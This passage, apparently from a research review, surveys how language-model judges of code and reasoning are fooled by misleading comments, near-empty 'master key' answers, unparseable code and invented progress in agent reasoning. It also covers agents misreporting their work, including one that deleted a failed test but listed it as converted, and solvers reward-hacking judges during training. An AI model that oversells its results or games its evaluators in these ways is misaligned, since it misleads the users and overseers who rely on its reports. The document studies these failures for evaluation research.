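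Deleting comments might prevent them from swaying a judge. *CodeJudgeBench* found that doing so lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges on the code-generation task from 70.3% to 69.3%, although Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 79.3%. The paper calls the average decline significant, but it is small compared with a 15-point bonus for claiming to be correct. Giving the judge the solver's whole response, including the explanation, raised the average to 71.4% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 82.0% to 80.6%. These were ordinary responses, and an explanation that is persuasive but wrong could have a different effect.

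Deleting comments leaves variable names and padding unchanged. The version of *CodeJudgeBench* published in July 2026 adds tests of variable naming and misleading comments, and reports that all the models were sensitive to both. So the weakness that Moon and colleagues described in older judges also affects reasoning models, at least those from mid-2025.

The wording of the judge's instructions seems to matter less consistently. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of judges in software engineering, concludes from earlier studies that verdicts are sensitive to the prompt as well as to the model and the task format. But when Crupi and colleagues tried four prompts, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the test results on Java stayed low, between 0.15 and 0.21 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

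### Rewritten code and human-written code

Crupi and colleagues also changed the code itself without changing its behaviour. They took 332 correct functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both accepted, and rewrote each one by, for example, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or swapping two independent statements. GPT-4-turbo accepted only 79% of the rewritten Java functions and 64% of the Python ones. GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 54% of the Java functions and 46% of the Python ones.

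Some of these reversals are probably noise. The functions were chosen because both judges had accepted them once, and a judge that accepted some of them by luck would reject a few on a second reading even if they were unchanged. But noise on the scale that Ayyagari and Yagubyan measured would not explain a loss of 36% or more.

The same functions also tested whether the judges could spot a bug. An automatic tool made one small change to each function, and both judges rejected at least 88% of the changed versions. Yet GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong Java functions in the main study, most of which other models had written. Models' bugs are evidently much harder to spot than the tool's, so a judge that does well on inserted bugs may still do badly on real ones.

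The study's best-known finding is that judges underrate code written by people. Crupi and colleagues computed a bias coefficient, which is the same as the judge–truth gap, for each judge and each source of code. On Java, the coefficient averaged −0.37 for human-written functions across the eight judges and was positive for every model's functions.

That comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because all of the human-written functions were correct. They were the benchmark's reference solutions, and Crupi and colleagues had discarded every problem whose reference solution failed its tests. The gap for these functions could therefore not exceed zero, so the coefficient could not be positive. Much of the model-written code was wrong, so its coefficient could be.

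A fairer comparison uses correct functions only. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient of −0.47 on human-written Java means it accepted 53% of those functions. It accepted 72% of all correct Java functions, including the human-written ones, so it must have accepted more than 72% of the correct functions written by models. This difference of at least 19 points supports the claim that the judge treats human code more harshly.

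Human authorship may not be the cause. The human-written functions cover every problem in the set, while the correct model-written ones cover only the problems that models could solve, which are probably easier to judge too. Human code may also call more helper functions from elsewhere in its project, which the judge couldn't see. To separate these explanations, one would have to compare correct human and model solutions to the same problems.

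### Code that cannot run

The opposite test is to damage a program and see whether the verdict changes. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, found such a case while repeating an earlier evaluation. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and two versions of it trained with GRPO answered 421 short Python problems. One version was rewarded by execution tests and the other by a language-model judge. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, saw the problem, a reference solution and the answer, and replied with a single character, 1 or 0.

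In the original run, about 0.4% of each solver's answers were not valid Python. In the repeat, the untrained model's rate stayed at 0.4%, but the trained versions' rates rose to 63% and 67%. Nearly all of the invalid programs had an extra or mismatched closing bracket, so they could not run. Fetanat could not find the cause. The files, or the way the software loaded them, may have been at fault, and there is no evidence that training was responsible.

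The judge's headline score fell only slightly, even though most of the programs were no longer valid. Fetanat used Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts at a problem succeeds, counting the judge's approval as success. For the version trained on a judge's rewards, Pass@32 fell from 96.7% to 94.0%, while the share of valid programs fell from 99.6% to 33.1%.

Part of the reason is that the measure requires only one approval in 32 attempts, so a solver can fail most of the time and still score well. When the judge graded a single attempt, the damaged solver scored 16 points below the untrained one, but with 128 attempts the difference was 0.7 points. Under execution tests, the two still differed by 15.9 points at 128 attempts.

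The other reason is that the judge approved code that could not run. It accepted 60.6% of the damaged solver's invalid programs and 83.4% of the valid ones, and more than half of the programs it approved were invalid. Fetanat confirmed this with a paired test that added one extra bracket to the untrained model's answers. The judge accepted 84.1% of these answers before the change and 60.2% after it. With brackets added to about 60% of all answers, Pass@32 fell by only 0.24 points.

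A weaker judge, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, was more sensitive to the damage. With the same prompt, it accepted 81.6% of the damaged solver's valid programs, about as many as the larger judge, but only 30.4% of the invalid ones. Its Pass@32 fell by about 16 points between the two runs. The larger judge's fell by less than 3 because it accepted twice as many invalid programs. Fetanat doesn't explain why the larger judge accepted so many. It may have recognised the intended program and read past the stray bracket, as a human reviewer skimming the code might, but nobody has tested that.

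A simple remedy is to run Python's parser, which checks a program's syntax without running it. Counting approvals only for programs that parse lowers the damaged solver's score at 128 attempts from 96.4% to 66.5%, still well above the 28.3% that execution gives. But the execution figure is too low, because many of the problem statements didn't give the function name that the tests expected. Supplying the names in a separate run raised the untrained model's Pass@128 on those problems from 12.5% to 79.4%. The gap between the judge and the tests is therefore partly due to a fault in the tests. That fault doesn't explain why the judge accepted invalid programs, since a program that doesn't parse cannot pass any test.

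### Near-empty answers

Judges have accepted responses that contain no solution, even when given a reference answer to compare them with. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their solver was producing only stock phrases that introduce a solution, and the judge kept accepting them. They called such inputs "master keys" because the same few worked on very different questions.

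They then tested ten near-empty answers, including a blank space, single punctuation marks and stock openings in several languages. The questions came from three sets of mathematics problems and two of general reasoning. They gave the judge the question, the correct answer and the near-empty response. The standard prompt told it to say NO if the solution was unclear or incomplete, so every acceptance was a false positive. The table gives each judge's average false-positive rate over all near-empty answers and question sets, its rate for the worst combination of the two, and its agreement with human graders on ordinary answers, measured by Cohen's kappa.

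| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not reported |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

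A judge's agreement with human graders did not predict how well it resisted near-empty answers. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, but accepted near-empty answers more than four times as often. Agreement was measured on ordinary answers, none of which resembled a lone colon, so the measurement couldn't detect the problem.

The rates behind these averages also vary widely by subject, so a judge that passes this test in one subject may fail it in another. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 0.7% of near-empty answers on one of the general-reasoning sets and 28.2% on competition mathematics. o1 accepted 17.6% on grade-school mathematics and 0.4% on competition mathematics.

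#### Training a judge to resist

To fix the flaw, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of it. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence, which usually restates the problem without solving it. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to the original set and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined set. None of the ten test inputs was among the added sentences.

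The smaller model, Master-RM-7B, then accepted 0.1% of near-empty answers on average, and it agreed with people as often as GPT-4o did. The fragments account for only part of the drop in acceptance. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on only the original 160,000 examples, already accepted just 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. Adding the fragments mainly removed the remaining bad cases, such as an 11.5% acceptance rate for a blank space. The training covered only phrases that begin a solution, and Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens with phrases that usually end one, such as a claim to have checked the answer.

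Simpler remedies were unreliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Removing the question from the prompt, so that the judge saw only the response and the correct answer, worked far better in mathematics, where Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On one of the general-reasoning sets, its rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%. In general reasoning, a judge also often needs the question to decide whether two answers mean the same thing.

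#### Larger and newer judges

Within the Qwen2.5 family, acceptance of near-empty answers did not fall steadily as model size increased. The 0.5-billion-parameter model accepted the fewest, but its agreement with people was only 0.10. Acceptance rose at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Fetanat's study used Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B as its two judges, and there too the larger one was much more likely to accept an answer that it should clearly have rejected.

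Al Masoud and colleagues attribute this to judges solving the question themselves instead of assessing the response, a tendency they say increases with model size. Such a judge outputs YES if its own solution matches the reference, regardless of the response. The effect of removing the question fits this account well, since a judge can't solve a question it isn't given. The results for Llama 3 70B don't fit, because it accepted 89.1% of near-empty answers on competition mathematics and 83.4% on grade-school problems, although it would solve far fewer of the competition problems.

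Later open models still have the flaw. *AdvJudge-Zero* (December 2025) found short, meaningless answers that fooled six Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set. Lyu and colleagues' judge that accepted a lone bracket is another example, from 2026. The newest commercial judge in Zhao and colleagues' test is Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, so their rates can't be used to predict how often models of late 2026 would be fooled. The rates also don't carry over directly to code, where checking that the answer contains a program would stop all ten of the inputs they tested.

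### Why verdicts move

Length fits the results better than style does, because longer variable names and more padding both increased acceptance. A common explanation is that judges treat good style as a sign of correctness, and Moon and colleagues suggest that a judge may take long variable names for a mark of sophistication. But the names they tested were random letters, which no style guide would recommend, and the comment crediting an expert had no average effect. Length can't explain the effect of the comment declaring the code correct, which adds only two words but moved Gemini's verdicts on Python programs about as much as four unused functions did. Gemini seems to have taken that comment at face value.

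Crupi and colleagues suggest that judges are harsher on human code because of familiarity, as it may seem less natural to a model than code written by models. The evidence for this is thin. The harsher treatment could be due to harder problems. Random names ought to look unnatural to any reader, yet they made most judges more lenient. A judge should also be most familiar with its own code, but only GPT-4-turbo favoured its own, and by an amount that Crupi and colleagues class as negligible.

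A third possibility, which has more support, is that judges don't reliably work out what a program does and so rely on whatever else they are shown. Crupi and colleagues examined a sample of wrong functions that judges had accepted, and in 37% of cases the judge had missed the faulty behaviour. In a sample of correct functions that judges had rejected, a third of the rejections rested on invented faults, such as errors in statements that the function did not contain. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to predict a program's output instead of judging code. Irrelevant changes to the code and misleading text lowered performance by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. The advantage of reasoning models on *CodeJudgeBench* also supports this explanation.

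Random names also fit this explanation. Across four judges and four languages, they lowered discrimination in 14 of 16 cases, as one would expect if the original names had helped the judge follow the program. But the explanation doesn't predict whether a judge will become more lenient or stricter. A judge that can't follow a program could just as well reject it as accept it, and Gemini did become stricter with one-character names.

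The judge's failure to trace programs does not explain its verdicts on near-empty answers, which contain nothing to trace, or on answers with an extra bracket, which can be spotted without tracing. In those cases the judge seems to have made little use of the answer. Both studies also gave it a correct solution, which it could look at instead.

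## Explanations and reasoning traces that persuade the judge

A judge that can't work out what a program does may rely on the solver's explanation of the code, its reasoning trace or its closing summary. These are evidence because they may record things that the code doesn't show, such as which tests the solver ran or which part of the task it gave up on. But the solver is also making a case for work that the judge is about to score, and training can make persuasive accounts more common.

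*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) includes a session in which a user asked an agent to update a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. The agent failed to convert one test and deleted it. It mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but its summary listed the tests as converted, with a tick beside them. A judge that read only the summary would have been misled, but could have caught the problem by also reading the reasoning.

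*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) points out that tests written by the agent may share its blind spots, so even a true report that they passed can be weak evidence that the code is correct.

### Rewriting the reasoning and keeping the actions

*Gaming the Judge* provides the cleanest measurement of how much a judge relies on the solver's account, though it studies agents that book, shop and search on the web rather than agents that write code. Its preliminary experiment compared two live agents, both built on GPT-5-mini, that succeeded about equally often on 50 tasks. But two judges, GLM-4.1V and GPT-4o, overstated the confident-sounding agent's success rate by 19.6 and 22.9 percentage points.

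In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote only the reasoning in 800 finished trajectories, using five strategies. Two changed only the style, making the agent sound either confident or slow and careful. The other three changed the content by inventing progress, blaming website faults that had not occurred, or redefining the task so that partial work seemed to satisfy it.

In one task, the agent had to find a hot-spring package starting on 30 March, but it clicked on 31 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the attempt as a failure because of the wrong date. When the agent's reasoning was rewritten to say that the agent had selected 30 March and that the system had confirmed the date, Gemini marked the attempt as a success, although the click on 31 March was still in the record.

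Invented progress had the largest effect, raising the false-positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points. With it, GLM-4.1V and Qwen-2.5-72B accepted more than half of the failed attempts. o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 were much less affected. A confident style alone typically added 5 to 10 points, and a careful style added less. Moon and colleagues found a similar pattern with code comments. Comments declaring a program correct changed verdicts a great deal, while comments crediting it to an expert had no effect on average.

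Difficulty in reading screenshots explains only part of this. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's false-positive rate by 27.3 points with screenshots, and still raised it by 17.5 points when written captions replaced them.

The effect could be larger or smaller for code. A judge can compare a claim about code directly with the program text, which may be easier than checking a claim against a series of web pages. But the web agents in this study couldn't alter their environment, whereas a coding agent can write its own tests and edit files, so it can produce misleading evidence to support a misleading account.

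### Warnings, rubrics and extra computation

*Gaming the Judge* also tried several remedies that require no training, including a prompt that told the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning and to rely on the goal, the actions and the screenshots instead. With this warning, invented progress raised the false-positive rates of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 by 3 points instead of 7.5, and GPT-4o's by 18 instead of 27. For Pixtral-12B, a small open model, the rise was still 32 points, down from 36.

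Another remedy was to have the judge first write a rubric of the key points that a successful attempt had to meet, then assess the attempt against it. This helped some judges, but less consistently than the warning did.

The experimenters also gave the judge more computation, by taking a majority vote over several verdicts or by letting it reason for longer. They report the results as percentages, which fit the paper's other figures only if they are relative to the original false-positive rate. Invented progress raised GPT-4o's rate by about 93% with 4 votes and about 84% with 32, while the increase from a confident style shrank from roughly 23% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained more from longer reasoning. Its increase from invented progress shrank from about 36% to 22% when its reasoning budget grew from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

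The stronger remedies reduced the flip rate by up to 30–40% of its value, but they also lowered recall (the true-positive rate) by 10 to 20 points. The paper concludes that the remedies mostly make the judge stricter, without making it better at telling real progress from invented progress. A stricter judge would turn fewer failures into successes whatever it was shown, so a lower flip rate is weak evidence that a judge has learned to check claims. Withholding untampered reasoning lowered o4-mini's recall by about 13 points, which suggests that honest reasoning helps a judge recognise success.

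### How strong judges differ from weak ones

A solver's reasoning can mislead a judge even when nobody has altered it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had reasoning models answer factual questions and mathematics problems, without instructing them to be persuasive. They then asked judges to assess each answer with and without the reasoning that produced it. The experiments did not include code.

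On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct. When Qwen3-8B also served as the judge, it accepted 57.8% of all its answers before seeing any reasoning and 88.0% afterwards. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the acceptance rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%.

The table shows how often each judge accepted wrong and correct answers, calculated from the published figures. Each pair of numbers gives the rate without the reasoning and then with it.

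| Solver | Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 84% → 96% |
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 89% → 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 91% → 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 23% → 91% | 74% → 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | 17% → 87% | 94% → 97% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 63% | 92% → 78% |

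Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges are more selective and can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors. Claude's accuracy on Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but its discrimination fell from 0.62 to 0.48, because the share of correct answers it accepted fell by more than the share of wrong answers it rejected rose. Its accuracy rose only because more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so rejecting more answers of both kinds raised accuracy overall. DeepSeek-V3.1, the third strong judge, improved its discrimination, but only from 0.46 to 0.52.

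The instructions may have contributed to this strictness. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, without reasoning first. Some of Claude's apparent rejections may therefore have reflected doubt rather than a judgment that the answer was wrong. A judge that could work through the question before replying might make better use of the solver's reasoning.

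Strong judges lost their advantage when DeepSeek-V3.1 was the solver. Its reasoning reduced the discrimination of all six judges tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself, to 0.15 or less. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks plausible and well structured even when the answer is wrong, but they didn't test this. GPT-4o's false-positive rate rose by 70 points when it saw DeepSeek's reasoning, but by only 6 or 7 points when it saw reasoning from Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. A more capable solver may be more persuasive, but a jump as large as DeepSeek's may be due to some particular feature of its reasoning.

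When most answers are correct, a judge's accuracy can hide its tendency to accept wrong answers that come with persuasive reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, where 94% of Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, showing the reasoning raised the same model's accuracy as a judge from 75.2% to 94.6%, but the judge then accepted 99% of all answers. On 140 answers to competition problems, half of them wrong, showing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%.

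#### What makes the reasoning persuasive

Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one stating how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, without changing the answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the sentences came at the start, but only to 39.2% when they came at the end. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% with the sentences at the start and only to 86.0% with them at the end.

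Longer text doesn't always make judges more lenient. Padding a program with unused functions made Gemini more lenient in Moon and colleagues' experiment, but padding the reasoning with irrelevant facts made most judges stricter. Coherence seems to matter more than length here. Replacing the true irrelevant facts with false ones had no consistent further effect. Qwen3-8B accepted fewer answers when all the inserted facts were false (47.6%), but GPT-4o accepted slightly more (23.4%). The results aren't broken down by whether the answer was correct, so they show that coherence affects verdicts, but not whether judges are right to use it.

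#### Whether judges can check reasoning

Reasoning is useful as evidence only if the judge can tell whether it is sound. *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested this with 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. A language model replaced one middle step in each solution with a plausible step that didn't follow from the previous ones. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini then read the full solutions and looked for an error.

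The judges reported an error in 88–94% of the altered solutions, but also in 40–55% of the originals. They identified the exact faulty step in only 56–68% of cases. When the experimenters deleted 70% of the steps in the middle of a solution, the judges still rated its completeness at around 3 out of 4. A solver could therefore leave out the step where its argument fails and still appear thorough.

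The false alarms contrast with how readily judges accepted DeepSeek's wrong answers. The tasks differed, but so did the instructions. Mittal and Arike asked judges to find an error, while Tu and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct. Judges may tend to find whatever the question suggests.

### Judges of software repairs

For code, the closest evidence comes from *R2E-Gym*, in which Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict whether a coding agent's attempt was correct. Papers on coding agents often call such a judge a verifier. This one read the task, the agent's trajectory and the final patch without running any code.

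The agent solved 34.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt. When the verifier chose among 26 attempts, the figure rose to 42.8%. Jain and colleagues then trained a second verifier that saw only the patch, and its choices solved 37.6%. They take this drop as a sign that the first verifier relies on the agent's thoughts, since the patch alone determines whether a repair is correct.

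The drop alone can't support that conclusion, because a trajectory also contains the commands the agent ran and their output, including test results. When a third verifier read the trajectory without the agent's thoughts, its choices solved 41.4% of the problems, so the thoughts account for only 1.4 of the 5.2 points lost. They mattered more when the verifier had to classify single attempts as correct or incorrect. Its accuracy was 71.8% with the full input, 68.8% without the thoughts and 68.0% with the patch alone. Overall, then, the thoughts helped the verifier on both measures.

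An analysis of the verifier's attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input, suggests that the agent's thoughts can also mislead it. In the example analyzed, the verifier accepted a wrong attempt at an issue in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The two passages that received the most attention were the agent's own statements of success. One said that the fix worked, and the other listed achievements such as handling edge cases. One would expect this pattern if the verifier took the agent's word, but it is a single example, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that removing it would change the verdict.

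Jain and colleagues found that the verifier worked best when combined with tests. Ranking attempts by tests that another model had written solved 43.7% of the problems, about the same as the verifier alone, but combining the two solved 51.0%. The two methods must therefore often fail on different problems, as expected if the verifier relies partly on the agent's account of its work while the tests check only the code.

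#### Later verifiers

Later verifiers still read the agent's account. Shum and colleagues compared five verifiers, including their own and the one from *R2E-Gym*, and all received the trajectory, but they didn't repeat the experiment of removing it. They also found that a verifier trained only on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 selected among Qwen3-Coder-Flash's attempts almost as well as one trained on Qwen's own (58.2% and 58.6% of problems solved). The first verifier therefore can't have depended heavily on one model's way of reporting success. But nobody had optimised either solver against the verifier, so this result doesn't show how it would handle an account written to persuade.

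Without training for the task, a model can be nearly useless at judging whether a coding agent succeeded. In *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) gave Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model, 43,445 trajectories from a coding agent and asked whether each had resolved the issue. It accepted 85% of the successes and 85% of the failures, and explicitly rejected only 51 of the 14,704 failures. Most of its other responses contained no usable verdict. After training on attempts labelled by unit tests, it still accepted 85% of the successes but only 36% of the failures.

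That training raised discrimination from about zero to 0.49, but the trained model still accepted more than a third of the failures. Hu and Chong didn't vary the agent's thoughts separately from its actions, so the untrained model may have accepted the agent's claims, or it may have lost track of records that could run to 64,000 tokens. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) also describes verifiers that don't execute code as sometimes sensitive to style, but as background rather than a new result. It is still unclear whether an agent's thoughts persuade current verifiers. An experiment could settle this by rewriting the thoughts and keeping the commands, output and patch unchanged, as *Gaming the Judge* did for web tasks.

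### Overstated success without prompting

In *Gaming the Judge*, the experimenters asked for the misleading accounts. Zhang's study, from the research organisation Transluce, looked for such accounts in about 8,600 ordinary coding sessions, taken from Transluce's own work and from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions with open-source developers.

Zhang defines overselling as making overconfident, misleading or false statements, for example by declaring an incomplete task finished or concealing an error that is still occurring. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching users. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 *SWE-chat* sessions (roughly 86) but only 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions (roughly four), so the headline figure of about 2% applies only to *SWE-chat*.

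The two groups differed in their users and tasks, and the study doesn't establish why their rates were so far apart. Each model also handled a different, non-random set of sessions, so the results can't be used to rank the models.

Zhang's measurements also came from a language-model judge, which read each transcript and applied a detailed rubric that Claude Fable had drafted and people had reviewed. The team refined the rubric mainly to avoid false accusations in severe cases, so the judge may have missed some real cases, especially where the agent's account was convincing.

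A more objective method is to compare the agent's claims with a log, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) does for agents that review a set of files. The log records which files' contents reached the agent. A run counts as overclaiming if the agent says it read files in full, at least one of those files was untouched, and the agent gave no qualification that excuses the gap. It counts as an admission if the agent discloses that its reading was incomplete, and as an omission if the agent doesn't mention the gap. The distinction matters for judging code because a judge can check an explicit claim against the log but may never notice an omission.

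*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) applied a similar check to agents' claims that they had fixed something. It re-examined ten claims from one multi-agent system and found that 40% of those about code were false. The sample is far too small to give a general rate. The figure also can't be compared directly with Zhang's, because it is a share of claims about fixes, while Zhang counted severe cases among all sessions.

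For a judge, the more relevant number would be how often an agent claims success after it has failed. The *SWE-chat* rate doesn't measure this, because the agent presumably succeeded in many of the sessions and had nothing to oversell. The rate probably also depends on the kind of work. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, the Redwood Research blog post that inspired Zhang's categories, describes its author's use of agents for long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, which the author thinks makes such behaviour both more common and more visible. People are also most likely to need a language-model judge for tasks that are hard to check.

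## What happens when a solver is optimised against a judge

In most of the mistakes described so far, the judge misjudged answers that nobody had optimised to win its approval. When a solver is optimised against the judge, the judge's verdicts determine which answers the solver gives next, and therefore which errors the judge will have to catch.

### One turn of the loop

The self-play experiment in Zhou shows the loop in a simple form, with one model as both solver and judge. Each round has four steps:

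1. The solver writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The judge reads each answer without a reference and scores it from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. For each question that drew both verdicts, the training program pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one.
4. DPO trains the solver on these pairs, and the updated solver starts the next round.

Correctness affects this loop only through the judge's verdicts. In the main experiment, 20.9% of the solver's answers were correct at the start, and the judge accepted 96% of the correct answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would accept about 20 correct and 51 wrong, and nearly all of the 28 it rejected would be wrong. If accepted and rejected answers were paired at random, both would be wrong in about 70% of pairs. Such a pair can teach the solver only which kind of wrong answer the judge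 accepts. The true share may be higher, because both answers in a pair are to the same question, and a solver that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again.

A judge that made mistakes at random would do less harm, because the solver couldn't learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. In one study, the experimenters reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on competition mathematics, compared with 75.9% under correct rewards. In another, the checker for a set of arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded answers containing "python". The solver ended with 0.6% of its answers correct, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker.

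Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws of this kind in a language-model judge. They added a bonus to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praise of itself, and trained Qwen3-4B on the total. In six of eight settings, the total kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, the solver scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus. In the other two settings, the solver never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature to begin with.

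### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou's judge had no deliberately planted flaw. Qwen3-4B trained for two rounds on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and then answered 1,319 problems held out from training. Averaged over three random seeds, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the model's accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. After training, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones, so its verdicts barely distinguished between them.

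An accuracy of 20% is very low for this model, which solves about 93% of the same problems under less restrictive instructions. Zhou lowered it on purpose by switching off the model's reasoning and asking for only a final answer and a short trace. The judge was also restricted, to at most 256 tokens for its scores and explanation. The experiment is therefore closer to a case where a solver works at the limit of its ability than to normal use of Qwen3-4B on easy arithmetic.

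Other sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points on a smaller set of 128 questions. A strict judge was no safer. The 8-billion-parameter judge accepted the fewest wrong answers before training (44%), but when Zhou tested a frozen copy of it on the trained solver's wrong answers, it accepted 93% of them, the most of the three sizes tested this way. The accepted answers were neatly laid out, with wrong arithmetic and no padding or decoration, and were shorter on average than the earlier ones.

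Extending training from two rounds to five left acceptance near 90% and accuracy flat. With other methods, longer training has lowered the solver's accuracy. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a solver that improved at first and then lost much of its accuracy late in training, while its reward from the evaluator kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a judge that had done well on fixed answers gave reliable rewards for about 450 training steps. Its scores then diverged from GPT-4o's and the solver's accuracy fell, which an audit ending at step 400 would have missed.

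#### Whether the judge is to blame

The inflation came from using the judge's verdict as the reward, rather than from DPO itself. Zhou tested this by changing the reward while keeping the algorithm and data the same. In this comparison, rewarding the judge's verdict raised acceptance by 14 points and left accuracy flat. When the reward was instead an exact match with the known answer, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge–truth gap moved by less than one.

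The control also shows that, with this recipe, even a perfect reward raised the solver's accuracy by only three points. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that the judge's errors prevented the solver from learning. The rise in accepted wrong answers is the stronger finding.

#### Solvers that are usually right

The gap was much smaller when the solver was usually right. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3 models got 76–88% of answers correct and the gap was 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, 89% of the answers were truthful and the judge slightly understated the solver's accuracy. Benchmark difficulty mattered less than how often the solver failed. On hard competition problems, Qwen3-4B was right 64% of the time when it could reason, and the gap before training was 8.6 points.

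The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, which explains part of this. It is less clear whether high accuracy also makes the wrong answers harder to optimise. Zhou trained the step-by-step solver only once, and letting it reason changed what the judge read as well as how often the solver was right. Lyu and colleagues offer some support from a different setup, in which solvers exploited reference-based judges on hard problems but never on easy ones.

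#### Three runs out of five

The five Gemma-3-12B runs described earlier used the same loop. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 65% to between 81% and 86% in three of them and ended at 60% and 64% in the other two. Accuracy stayed at about 24% in all five. In the three runs where acceptance rose, the judge's false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, and the share of answers that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Gemma's persuasive errors came with longer answers, whereas Qwen's came with shorter ones, so a filter built to catch one solver's persuasive errors might miss another's.

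The five runs differed only in their random seed. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar split, in which 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers.

### The same errors fool other judges

A solver might exploit a peculiarity of the one judge it trained against, in which case a second judge would catch it. Zhou tested this by giving the Qwen3-4B solver's answers to four judges not used in training. The table shows the results for one seed, before and after the first round of training. The rates for correct answers are calculated from the published false-positive rates and discrimination.

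| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
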